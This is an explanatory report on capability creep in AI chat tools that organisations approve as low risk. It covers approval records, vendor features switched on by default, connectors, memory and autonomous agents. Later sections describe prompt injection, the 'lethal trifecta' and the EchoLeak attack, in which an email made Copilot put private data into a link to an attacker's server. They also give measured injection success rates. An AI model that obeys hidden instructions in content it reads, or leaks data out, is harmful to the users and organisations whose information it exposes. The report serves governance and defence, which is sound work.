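# When approved AI chat tools gain new capabilities: risk classification, review and monitoring

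## What a low-risk approval covers

Companies, universities and public bodies often review AI chat tools such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude before staff may use them for work. A tool meant for drafting and summarising tends to be rated low risk. But vendors keep changing their products, and a tool that could only write text when it was approved may later search the web, run code, remember earlier conversations or carry out tasks in other software. If nobody reassesses the tool, the organisation is relying on a review of an earlier version. Capability creep is this growth in what an approved tool can do without a matching new assessment.

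### The model and the product around it

A chat tool is built around a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the model on vast amounts of text until it can continue a passage convincingly. The provider, the company that supplies the tool, adds a chat window, filters, settings and standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It sometimes also adds a memory of past conversations or links to other programs.

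The line between model and product is hard to draw. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many of them confused the terms "model" and "system". They propose that a model is the trained parameters plus their architecture, which is the arrangement in which the computer uses them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes input and delivers output, and the configuration joining these to any other components. Under these definitions, the standing instructions are part of the system because they contain no trained parameters. A database of documents that the tool searches is also part of the system.

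A provider can change the model or the software around it without changing the other. It can add web search by writing software for the existing model. The model produces a search request in a set format, the software runs the search and returns the results, and the model uses them to write its answer. The provider can also replace the model without changing the chat window. An agent is a system that takes actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. The European Commission acknowledges in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the line between agents and other AI is blurry and still moving, so a chat tool can become an agent without any obvious moment when it does.

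### How an organisation approves a tool

The University of Waterloo's *Approval & Support* describes a fairly typical approval process. The unit that wants a tool defines its purpose, its users, the data involved and where the vendor will store that data. Security and legal staff then examine the vendor's controls, its subcontractors, how long it keeps data and whether it trains on them. If the tool will handle personal information, they also carry out a privacy assessment. Procurement staff negotiate a contract, and technical staff configure the tool. A tool with both a contract and an assessment is "Approved", and staff may use it with confidential data. A tool with an assessment but no contract is "Reviewed for Limited Use", and staff may use it only for the reviewed purpose or with public data.

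Under Georgia Tech's draft *AI Tool Approval Standard* (2026), specialists decide once which kinds of data a given combination of product, licence tier and access route may handle, to avoid repeating the full review for every request. Later requests that match the combination pass quickly, and new combinations go back to the specialists. Vendors supply part of the evidence. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, provides a template called the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, in which vendors describe their product's functions, purpose and training data.

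The outcome is an approval record, which states which tool, features, data, users and uses the organisation assessed and allowed. Staff usually see only a line of it, on an approved list. Approval may also be conditional. In that case, a department head at the University of Chicago must sign a letter accepting the risk, according to the university's *Generative AI Service Requests Overview*.

### Why drafting and summarising rate as low risk

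California rates a tool as low, moderate or high risk based on the product, its underlying data and how the department wants to use it, according to the state's *Do risk assessment and prepare procurement package*. Low-risk office work has its own short form, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025). A department may use the form only if the data are public information, the use is narrow, and a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do limited harm. Staff tick the uses that apply, such as summarisation, grammar correction or drafting email templates, and the chief information officer and the information security officer sign. Procurement can proceed once the department has submitted the form, according to the state's announcement, *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025).

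The case for a low rating is reasonable. A text-only tool has only the information about the organisation that people type or paste into it, so a rule against pasting sensitive data limits what can leak. Its output has no effect until a person acts on it, so a bad summary does harm only if the reader fails to catch the error.

Organisations still disagree about some borderline uses. The *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* count writing and debugging code with an approved tool as low risk, alongside internal emails and meeting summaries, while California gives code generation as an example of moderate risk. Ratings depend on the use rather than the software, so the California form lists a chatbot for rewording text among its low-risk uses and an internal chatbot for process advice among its moderate examples.

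Yet several of California's safeguards limit what the tool can do. The department suggests running conversational tools without an external internet connection and turning off automatic reading of mail in email assistants. If staff switch on live web retrieval, it requires them to restrict it to the state's domains. For scheduling, it wants a person to confirm before the tool sends invitations. So the low rating depends partly on the tool being unable to do certain things, or not doing them without a person's confirmation.

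The US Senate approved three chat tools in March 2026 on a similar basis. The memo, which 404 Media printed in full in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, describes Copilot Chat as useful for drafting, summarising and research. It also tells staff that Copilot Chat reaches no Senate data except what they put in a prompt, and does not search drives, email or Teams chats on its own. That assurance describes the tool's configuration, which can change.

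### What the record fixes and what it leaves out

Georgia Tech limits each approval to an "Approved Scope" with three parts: the edition and licence tier, the data that staff may enter, and who may use the tool and for what purpose. Other organisations publish less about what their approvals cover. The table compares Georgia Tech's scope and California's form with two public lists, the University of Chicago's *Approved and Restricted AI Tools* and Southern Methodist University's (SMU) *Using AI Tools with University Data*.

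| | Georgia Tech scope | California form | Chicago list | SMU list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edition or licence | Yes | Yes | Free, paid or enterprise | Enterprise edition only, for non-public data |
| Data | Yes | Public information only | Yes | Yes |
| Use | Yes | Yes | A short purpose line | No |
| Model version | No | Yes | In a few rows | No |
| Features | No | No | Only if a feature has its own row | General warning |
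| Connectors | No | No | No | General warning |
| Autonomy | Outside the standard | No | No | General warning |

A connector lets the tool read from or write to another system, such as mail or files. The lower half of the table covers the things that change most in a chat tool, and it is mostly empty.

California comes closest to catching a change in a tool's features. Its form requires a department to submit a new, fuller assessment if it enables additional features beyond those outlined in the document. But the document outlines uses and has no field for the features the tool had at the time, so an official deciding whether web search is "additional" has little to compare it with.

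Chicago's entry for Copilot reads "Various purposes to support Microsoft Products". It permits even highly protected data, subject to approval by the university's research ethics board, and has a review date of January 17, 2025. The entry doesn't make clear whether the approval covers an agent inside Copilot. The same list is clearer about Anthropic's products, with separate rows for Claude Chat, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. A capability gets its own review when the vendor sells it under its own name, but may get none when the vendor adds it to a product already on the list.

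SMU is more direct, warning staff that approving a platform does not approve every feature or integration, and that a tool approved today may have different capabilities later. The warning is accurate, but it leaves each employee to notice when a tool has changed. Georgia Tech requires its reviewers to vet a new AI module in existing software before anyone enables it, and applies separate rules to agents that work with little or no human oversight. Both provisions depend on someone knowing that the module has been added.

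The full file may contain more than the list. ICMA, an association of local government managers, distributes a version of the GovAI template as its *AI FactSheet* (2025), which calls for details of configuration options, default settings, how often the model is updated, and whether customers have a choice about moving to a new model. A vendor's answers still describe the product only as it was on the day the vendor filled in the sheet.

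### Capability, permission and use

Suppose an events officer at a city council pastes the minutes of planning meetings into an approved chat tool for a summary. The tool has access only to the minutes. Some months later the provider adds a new capability, a mail connector that lets the tool search mailboxes and send messages. The council's administrator sets permissions that let the tool read the officer's own mailbox but not the shared mailbox for residents' complaints, and that prevent it from sending messages. The officer still asks for summaries of minutes, so the use has not changed.

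The tool's capability, permissions and use can each change independently. The administrator could give the tool access to the complaints mailbox, which would widen its permissions without changing its capability. The officer could start using it to summarise job applications, which would change only the use.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out autonomously with its tools and resources, such as running code or searching the internet. It argues for counting capabilities instead of individual tools, because many tools allow much the same action. In *ARC*, a proposal about robots, Eide and Holt (2026) separate capability from permission. They treat capability as a property of the machine and say permission depends on where it works and who oversees it, so a robot that can hand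 out medicine is not automatically authorised to do so on a ward.

Office AI tools often take their access permissions from the person using them. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* tells patients that Copilot draws on the public web and on whatever its user already has permission to see. Even with permissions unchanged, a tool that searches everything a person may open can find things that person would never have found. Operators of Australian critical infrastructure interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) said that AI analysis could show staff what a colleague earns without breaching any access rule.

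### What capability creep is not

Those interviews, with 32 people at 27 organisations between December 2025 and April 2026, are also the best evidence of capability creep. Participants said that vendors switched on features inside approved software, sometimes mentioning AI only in the small print, and that security teams found out late. The researchers spoke mainly to senior staff in three sectors, so the interviews are more reliable evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is.

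The older term function creep usually means putting a system to purposes beyond its original ones. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase and none had analysed it. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". Such a change looks like one more small step but is a change in kind that people ought to have argued about. The events officer who moves from minutes to job applications is a plain case, since the software has not changed. Koops's definition also covers some capability creep, since a summariser that starts sending mail has arguably changed its proper activity. Function creep begins with the people using the tool, so an organisation has to look at what they do with it, while capability creep usually begins with the provider or an administrator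 and shows up in features and settings.

According to a reply to Koops published by the AI Now Institute, a US research group, the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect repurposing rather than treat function creep as an exception. If that is right, an approval that assumes a fixed function is wrong from the start.

Model drift is a change in how the tool behaves while its features stay the same. (Engineers also use "drift" for a model losing accuracy as the world moves away from its training data.) One of the Australian participants complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want" and do not disclose which one is running. At the council, the summaries might begin to leave out residents' objections, and a reviewer comparing feature lists would miss the change because the tool would have no new feature or connector. A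 stronger replacement model can also bring new model capabilities, such as better coding, along with drift, which makes the two harder to separate.

Staff also use tools that their organisation never assessed, which many people call shadow AI. Only one of the 27 organisations reported no such use, and it had blocked these tools early. Some participants at other organisations estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of staff were involved. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues extend the term to unassessed features inside approved software, because these also bypass the organisation's checks. However, the two problems need different remedies. Several of the organisations were blocking public chatbots or giving staff an approved one, most often Copilot. These measures deal with unapproved tools but not with new features in the approved one.

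## How new capabilities reach an approved tool

An approved chat tool can gain a capability when the vendor releases a feature or replaces the model, when someone adds or changes a connector, or when someone inside the organisation loosens a setting. The vendor decides on features and models. An administrator, the employee who manages the organisation's account, usually decides on connectors and settings, and may not have taken part in the original review.

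### Features and their default settings

A vendor chooses when to release a feature and whether it starts on or off. Business versions usually give administrators a setting to override that choice, but a busy administrator may never open it. The vendor's default then determines whether employees get the feature.

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, reversed its approach to introducing new capabilities within a year. GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant for programmers, separate from the office Copilot that the US Senate approved. Besides a chat window, it has an agent mode that edits files and runs commands over several steps in a developer's code editor. On 3 November 2025, GitHub gave administrators a policy for switching agent mode on or off. By then every user already had agent mode, including those in organisations that had approved Copilot for its chat. GitHub set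 the policy to Enabled to avoid disrupting people's work, so agent mode stayed on unless an administrator switched it off.

The next day, GitHub fixed a fault in how settings pass from an enterprise, the top-level account, to the organisations inside it. If the enterprise administrator had not configured a policy, it would now be disabled for those organisations, and they could not enable it themselves. GitHub said it would apply the same rule to future releases. It left on anything that organisations had already enabled because of the fault.

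In July 2026, by contrast, GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* announced that finished models would be on by default. Administrators had previously turned on each one by hand. They had 28 days to change the new policy before it affected anyone. Enforcement began on 26 August, and GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* explained that it would reach enterprises at different times up to 1 September. The policy applied to new models and to older ones that nobody had configured.

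On 28 August GitHub announced that chat on its website, chat in its mobile app and the Copilot cloud agent, which works on coding tasks on remote servers, would move to one experience and one policy. An administrator who had allowed chat and blocked the agent would then have a single policy for both. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot-Umbau*, wrote that the merger would happen on 28 September at the earliest and that GitHub would also begin storing chat data permanently. On 18 September GitHub mentioned, in half a sentence of a weekly list, that Copilot's code reviews could use shell tools, which run commands on a computer, to check a change.

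In a changelog entry of 24 September, GitHub then extended the default to features. According to *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, the entry introduced a "Default policy for new features" that starts at Enabled. Features that administrators left unconfigured would turn on 28 days later, on 22 October. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) gives the same date and terms.

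The change covered finished features, code review and the policy for MCP servers, which are programs that link AI tools to other software using a common format called the Model Context Protocol. The default therefore now applied to the setting that controls Copilot's access to outside tools and data, which Convective considers the setting with the most reach. Administrators could choose "Let organizations decide", but this did not keep features off, because each organisation's untouched settings would then follow the default. An enterprise that had left its settings alone in November 2025, when doing so kept features off, would have had them on by late October 2026.

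### ChatGPT Enterprise, from code execution to dots

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list changes to the versions of ChatGPT that companies and universities buy. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Enterprise/EDU Updates & Release Notes* (2026) republishes them, including the announcement of dots, assistants that keep working on tasks between conversations.

| Date | New capability | State on arrival |
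|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | Running Python code in canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel | Off until an administrator enables it |
| 25 February 2025 | Deep research, which browses the web over many steps | Available, ten queries a month per user |
| 4 June 2025 | Connectors to Google Drive, SharePoint, Dropbox and Box | Off until an administrator enables them |
| 8 August 2025 | ChatGPT agent, which browses, fills in forms and edits spreadsheets | Available; no default stated |
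| 22 April 2026 | Workspace agents, which run team workflows across connected apps | Off at launch; general release on 22 May |
| 25 June 2026 | Memory that draws on past chats, beyond details saved by hand | Early access for about two weeks, then on unless an administrator opts out |
| 9 July 2026 | Work, an agent for longer tasks across apps and files | Two-week preview on web and mobile, then on from 23 July |
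| 4 November 2026 | Dots | Preview for administrators, then on from 18 November unless they opt out |

Code execution and the first connectors stayed off until an administrator enabled them. The new memory, Work and dots were each set to turn on after about two weeks unless an administrator disabled them. OpenAI had allowed four weeks when it introduced shared projects in September 2025. Two weeks is enough time to change a setting, but very little for a full review like the University of Waterloo's.

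A feature that is off by default at launch may later be switched on by default. On 21 May 2026 OpenAI let staff share plugins, which are installable bundles of instructions and connections to other software, but kept sharing disabled for Enterprise customers. By 5 June it was on by default for eligible Enterprise customers. Defaults and release dates also vary by subscription. When OpenAI added a batch of connectors in November 2025, they were off by default on Enterprise plans and on by default on the cheaper Business plan. ChatGPT agent had reached Business customers (the plan was then called Team) and individual subscribers about three weeks before Enterprise customers. An approval record that lists only "ChatGPT" doesn't show which of these defaults applied.

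An administrator who follows the release notes can anticipate most of these changes. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* lists separate controls for improved memory and for Work. Administrators can see each person's dots and their connections, pause them and review their activity, according to Releasebot's copy of the notes. OpenAI also has an administrator guide to dots' computer capabilities, connected apps and messaging. But the people who approved the tool will hear of a change only if an administrator tells them or they read the notes themselves.

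### How many changes in a year

Between 5 November 2025 and 4 November 2026, OpenAI published 91 dated entries in these notes, the last three of which come from Releasebot's copy. About 40 added a capability, roughly one every nine days. An entry counts if at least one item in it let ChatGPT read, keep, change or send something it could not before, whether the feature was initially on or off. New models, administrative controls, pricing, layout changes and sharing between colleagues do not count. About ten more entries are borderline, such as the one that brought workspace agents to customers who hold their own encryption keys.

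The figure undercounts features, because one entry can contain many. The entry for 2 June 2026 introduced Sites, a feature for building small web apps, along with 66 plugins for individual products such as Salesforce. The fifth of eight items in the 20 August entry is a plugin that can read people's text messages on a Mac and send new ones. By default, it asks the user before sending.

The count of 40 entries overstates what any one organisation received. At least a dozen are about features that stayed off until an administrator enabled them. Some others depend on a product that the customer may not use, such as the read-only link to Epic, a system for hospital records. A better measure is what an Enterprise customer got without changing any settings. According to OpenAI's notes, such a customer got the new memory in July 2026 if its workspace was eligible, Work on 23 July, access to ChatGPT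 inside Microsoft Word on 1 October (if its Microsoft administrators also allowed the add-in) and Dots on 18 November. In about four months, a tool approved for drafting and summarising had gained a longer memory and two ways of working on tasks by itself.

The number comes from one vendor's product, which may change more often than most. It also depends on how a vendor groups its announcements, so it would be a poor basis for ranking vendors.

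### When the provider replaces the model

The provider also decides when to retire a model. On 11 March 2026 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and moved existing conversations to newer ones. On 9 April it replaced the fallback model, which takes over when a user reaches the main model's usage limit. The fallback does not appear in the model menu, so employees can't easily notice the swap, though an administrator could read about it in the release notes. A record that names the model version, as California's form does, goes out of date on the day of such a change.

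Replacing a model can add a capability. When o1 replaced o1-preview in December 2024, it could also work from uploaded images, which OpenAI presented as an improvement to the model. More often, release notes describe a change in how the model responds. In March 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3 Instant as producing fewer dead ends and caveats. A reviewer can learn the direction of the change from this description, but not its effect on the council's summaries.

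OpenAI has often held new models back from Enterprise customers until an administrator turned them on, as it did with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant. When GPT-6 came to the chat window in October 2026, OpenAI instead applied the access setting that administrators had already chosen for the GPT-6 Sol model, with no new preview period. Administrators could still turn GPT-6 off afterwards.

GitHub's default policy now applies to any Copilot model that nobody has configured. GitHub announces model updates in its changelog, and *About default availability of Copilot models* recommends that administrators keep up with releases and choose a setting for each. Since February 2026, people on individual plans have had immediate access to new models without this step, according to GitHub's *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (2026).

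### Connectors and plugins that change after approval

A connector involves more people. The vendor or an outside developer builds it, an administrator enables it, and an employee signs in with an account on the system it connects to. That system may have its own administrator, who also has a say in what the connector can reach.

OpenAI's changes to its Microsoft connectors in spring 2026 show how these decisions fit together. On 11 March it widened the permissions that the connectors request from Microsoft's systems, and a customer's Microsoft administrator had to approve them before new users could connect. The wider permissions did not enable any new features by themselves. On 13 March OpenAI announced "write actions", such as drafting emails and setting up meetings, which stayed off until a ChatGPT administrator enabled them for each app. On 8 April it added the ability to read shared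 mailboxes and send mail from them. At the council in the earlier example, the events officer's tool could now read the residents' complaints if the officer had access to that mailbox and the administrators had approved the new actions. An administrator may therefore have to approve wider permissions before there is a new feature to review.

Connectors can also change after an administrator has enabled them. Since November 2025, ChatGPT administrators have been able to approve individual actions in custom connectors, which an organisation builds itself or gets from a third party. An administrator refreshes the list of actions to pick up the developer's changes. OpenAI keeps new actions off until someone approves them, but an action that the developer has modified keeps its previous state. For example, if a council approved an action that updates a complaint's status, and the developer later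 made it email the resident as well, the modified action would still be on after a refresh. The administrator would have to notice the change or hear about it from the developer, since OpenAI's release notes cover OpenAI's own changes.

Plugins can change without that manual step. Since 28 August 2026, administrators have been able to import a collection of plugins from a GitHub repository, a shared store of files, and have ChatGPT update the collection every day. The administrator's rules on who may install a plugin, and which apps it may use, still override the repository. Anyone who can edit the repository can change what the plugins do within those rules. Administrators can export a list of the plugins in the public catalogue, but OpenAI warns that it may be 48 hours old, and it omits plugins made inside the workspace.

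KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* describes a stricter setting that GitHub gave administrators in November 2026. It forces Copilot's add-ons, including agents and MCP servers, to come through plugins, so administrators have fewer places to check.

### Settings that people loosen themselves

Some changes happen without any action by the vendor. GitHub lets administrators switch its default policy from Disabled to Enabled at any time, which immediately turns on every model that follows that policy.

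Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's notes, a ChatGPT user with several roles has had a permission if any of those roles grants it, even if another sets it to Off. An administrator who adds the events officer to a project group, perhaps only to share some files, could therefore also give the officer a capability that the ordinary staff role does not grant. A workspace owner can also let group managers change certain feature permissions for the roles assigned to their group.

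Another setting governs how often the tool asks for permission before it acts. Under OpenAI's default for connected apps, introduced in June 2026, ChatGPT reads from the apps without asking, but asks before an action that may have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Administrators can make it ask every time and set a different rule for each app.

Individual employees can also turn on some capabilities. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user can turn on a developer mode that gives the agent access to a web browser's debugging tools, including network traffic. This mode is off by default, and administrators can remove the option. Computer History, which records a person's activity in chosen apps and websites for ChatGPT to use, requires both an administrator's permission and the person's consent.

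Vendors don't announce changes that someone inside the organisation makes to these settings. But the organisation can see more about these changes than about those that arrive by any other route, because the evidence is in its own account. OpenAI records supported administrative events in audit logs, and a test tool shows which models a given member can use and which settings determine that access. Someone still has to check this evidence against what the approval allowed.

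### Why vendors turn features on, and what they hold back

Default-on settings give users the latest models without waiting for an administrator, according to GitHub's documentation. GitHub has also argued that immediate access on individual plans reduces friction and removes doubt about what is available. These are fair points, since an organisation that approved a tool because it was useful may want the better model, and staff who can't get a feature at work may use an unapproved tool that has it.

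Staying on an old version also has drawbacks. Since August 2026 OpenAI has let administrators turn off automatic updates to the ChatGPT desktop app, so they can review each release before staff receive it. But the organisation then has to install security fixes promptly itself, and OpenAI offers no extended support for older versions and no way to pin one.

Vendors do not enable everything by default. GitHub excludes unfinished models, open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and models that its data retention agreement does not cover. It also respects customers' limits on where their data may go. Claude Fable 5.2 requires data retention, so it arrived in November 2026 switched off for Business and Enterprise customers, according to GitHub's announcement. These exclusions depend on a model's maturity, licence or data handling rather than on what it can do, so a far more capable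 model with acceptable data terms would be on by default.

Administrators normally opt in to preview features through a setting GitHub provides, but there are exceptions. On the day the new feature default took effect, GitHub announced that "Bring Your Own Model", a preview that lets developers connect Copilot in Visual Studio to other models, was on by default in every edition of Visual Studio.

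A customer's strongest protection is that GitHub and OpenAI generally preserve explicit choices. GitHub never changes a model setting that an administrator has deliberately chosen, and when OpenAI removed the switch for canvas in 2024, it kept canvas off for customers who had already disabled it. An administrator who disables whatever the organisation has not reviewed can therefore expect those settings to last.

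The same rule also preserves an administrator's decision to allow a feature, although that feature may later gain new capabilities. When the text-message plugin arrived in August 2026, OpenAI put it under the existing control for Computer Use, the feature that lets ChatGPT operate a person's computer. Administrators who had explicitly allowed Computer Use before then had not decided whether ChatGPT could read text messages.

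GitHub is considering removing the state in which a model follows the default, so that administrators would have to set the global policy explicitly.

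## What browsing, code execution, memory and autonomous action add to risk

Drafting and summarising are rated low risk because a text-only tool has only the information people give it and changes nothing by itself. Each new capability weakens at least one of those conditions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* groups agent failures into the agent's own errors, manipulation by outsiders, and faults in the tools it relies on. A text-only tool can also make errors or be manipulated, but the result is usually only a bad answer.

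### Web browsing

Browsing improves many answers because the tool can look up recent information, but it also lets the tool read pages that nobody in the organisation chose or checked. When the council's events officer pasted in the minutes of a planning meeting, the officer knew where they came from. If the officer asks how other councils run street markets, the tool picks the sources, which could be web pages published by anyone.

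Browsing also sends information out. A search query goes to another company's server and may contain details from the conversation. A reviewer who checked where the provider stores data may not have asked who receives the queries.

The most serious new harm is prompt injection, in which the tool follows hostile instructions hidden in content it reads. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term, traces the problem to the way language models work in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they receive the user's request and the fetched content as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell who wrote which part. Their behaviour also varies from run to run, so a model that ignores a hostile instruction once may follow it the next time.

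Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. He says developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as merely a source of embarrassing answers. An organisation could make the same mistake by trusting its staff not to misuse the tool, even though the employee is a victim in a prompt injection.

A pasted document can also contain hostile instructions, but in a text-only tool the worst outcome is usually a misleading summary. The rule against pasting sensitive data doesn't cover what a browsing tool reads for itself. Reading the answer also helps less, because the hostile text may be on a page the user never opens.

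### Code execution

A text-only tool can write a program, but a person has to copy and run it. With code execution, the tool runs the program itself and can then open, change and create files.

The possible harm depends mainly on where the code runs. In an isolated environment with no network connection and only an uploaded spreadsheet, the most likely harm is a wrong total. On an employee's own computer, a faulty program could overwrite documents and a malicious one could copy them elsewhere. Some failures happen without an attacker. *With Great Capabilities* gives the example of an agent that overwhelms a database with poor or repeated queries, which could slow the system for everyone else.

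Code execution also has a safety benefit, since a program adds up a column of figures more reliably than a language model does by predicting text. But the organisation loses the chance to check a program before it runs, although most office staff couldn't have judged the code anyway. Somebody may still read the result afterwards. San Francisco's low risk rating for writing and debugging code is easier to defend when a programmer decides whether to run it.

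### Memory

The events officer's tool now remembers past conversations. Suppose the officer pastes in a resident's complaint in March to get help with a reply, then asks in June for a newsletter article about the same street. The tool may draw on the complaint and could include the resident's health problems in the draft, even if the officer followed the rules both times. A tool without memory could have made this mistake only if the officer had pasted in the complaint again.

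Memory can also make manipulation last. If a tool saves a hostile instruction from a web page as though it were the user's preference, it may follow that instruction weeks later, in a conversation that contains nothing suspicious. Starting a new chat used to clear the problem, but with memory on it may not, so anyone investigating a strange answer has to examine what the tool has stored as well as the conversation.

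Reviewers can easily overlook memory. *With Great Capabilities* treats it as a component of the agent, like the model and its instructions, and uses "capabilities" only for actions. An organisation that used only the framework's list of capabilities would leave memory out.

### Autonomous action

An agent can change things in other systems. The framework's list includes publishing official communications without human oversight, and making payments and reservations. An officer may notice if a text-only tool gets a resident's complaint wrong in a summary, but if an agent sends the resident a mistaken reply in the council's name, the council has to correct it in public.

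Willison worries that an agent may do damage by accident, for instance by deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database. He worries more that it may do damage because somebody has hidden instructions in the content it reads.

Autonomous action removes the safeguard of a person reading the answer before anything happens. Asking for confirmation restores part of that safeguard, but it is a weaker check. Someone reading a draft sees the whole text and decides what to do with it, while someone confirming the ninth step of a task sees one proposed action and may not know what the tool read in the previous eight. OpenAI's default for connected apps asks only before consequential actions, so the tool can read an entire mailbox without asking.

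### Why the risks do not simply add

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from a tool that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

Access to private data, exposure to outside content and the ability to send messages are each tolerable alone. A tool that searches the council's files but reads nothing from outside gives an outsider no way to instruct it. One that reads public web pages without access to private data may follow instructions on a hostile page, but it has nothing worth stealing. One that can send mail but works only from what the officer types is not exposed to hostile text.

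For a tool that holds private data, the chance of a theft is roughly a product of three chances:

*chance that hostile text reaches the tool × chance that the model obeys it × chance that a route out is open*

Multiplying the factors gives zero if any one of them is zero. A feature that lets a tool send data out therefore adds almost no risk if the tool reads only trusted text, but a great deal if it reads outside email. A reviewer who assesses the feature by itself would give it the same rating in both cases.

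A tool with mail and web access can be more dangerous than one with four capabilities that never touch outside content, so counting capabilities is not enough to judge risk. *With Great Capabilities* argues that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier, which is a reasonable rule of thumb. The Rule of Two, a guideline for agents, instead limits which of Willison's three properties may occur together.

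The properties often come together. A mail connector supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the officer. Data can leave through something as simple as loading an image or offering a link, because a request for a web address can carry information. Willison's example of a single product with all three properties is GitHub's MCP server, which could read text that strangers had posted publicly, access private code and publish the result. He says vendors can close such holes in their own products but can't protect customers who combine tools themselves, as MCP encourages them to do.

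This helps explain California's advice on low-risk tools. Running a chat tool without an external internet connection keeps out hostile web pages and closes one route for data to leave. Turning off automatic email reading stops the tool from routinely taking in text from strangers. If a vendor's update reverses either setting, other features that were previously safe may become dangerous.

The three properties together make data theft possible, but other harms require fewer of them. An agent that reads a hostile page and can delete files can do damage even if it cannot send data out.

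### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, had all three properties in early 2025. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found they could exploit the combination and reported the flaw, which they named EchoLeak, to Microsoft that January.

To exploit EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, an attacker only had to send the target an email. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the recipient didn't have to do anything, so the researchers called it a zero-click attack, the first known against an AI agent. Copilot could read both the email and the user's private material. Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the instructions in such attacks make the tool collect private data and put it in a web address that leads to the attacker's server.

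Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, and its severity score was 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The company fixed it on its own servers in May, Information Security Buzz reported. In its June advisory, Microsoft told customers they did not need to take any action, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft also said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, Windows Central reported. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of what an attacker could have done to a widely used product, but not of an actual theft.

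A fix on the vendor's side is probably faster than waiting for thousands of customers to install a patch, but it left organisations that had approved Copilot with nothing to install, and so no routine reason to reopen their approval records. Windows Central also reported that Copilot's default configuration had exposed users, so an organisation could have been at risk without loosening any settings.

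Willison regards EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated against a dozen products. He says vendors usually fix these by closing the route that data takes out. That reduces the last factor in the multiplication to zero for that route, but the model remains just as likely to obey hostile text. A later feature that opens a new route would expose the same weakness again.

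### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers now measure how often their models obey hostile text and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. In August 2025, Willison (2025) reported Anthropic's figure for Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a web browser. VentureBeat, The Decoder and TechRepublic (*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*) reported the 2026 results.

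| Date | System | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 123 test cases, working autonomously, no mitigations | 23.6% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| February 2026 | The same | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
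| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content that an agent processes | 3.77% on average |

The tests differ too much to form a single trend, but there has been improvement. The Gray Swan test is the only one in the table with a figure for the previous model, Opus 4.8, which failed 5.5 per cent of the time.

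The February results show why the number of attempts matters. If each of 200 attempts had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The measured 78.6 per cent suggests that the attack eventually succeeded in most test cases but failed in some however often it was repeated. Attackers can easily resend an email, so the success rate for a single attempt understates the danger.

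Opus 5's zero is impressive, but by a standard statistical rule of thumb, no successful attacks in 129 independent trials is consistent with a true success rate of slightly over 2 per cent, and real attackers will try things that testers did not. Anthropic has tested its browser extension against a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work, which is a harder test than a fixed list but doesn't cover undiscovered techniques. OpenAI said in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder. In a note on its alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which is also true of security tests.

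OpenAI's August figures also show that direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time. Indirect attacks, which reach the model through emails, web pages or files, succeeded about 75 times as often. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an employer worried about outsiders. TechRepublic points out that neither rate is the probability of a breach in real use. If the indirect rate did carry over, one hostile email to each of 1,000 employees would result in about 38 successful attacks.

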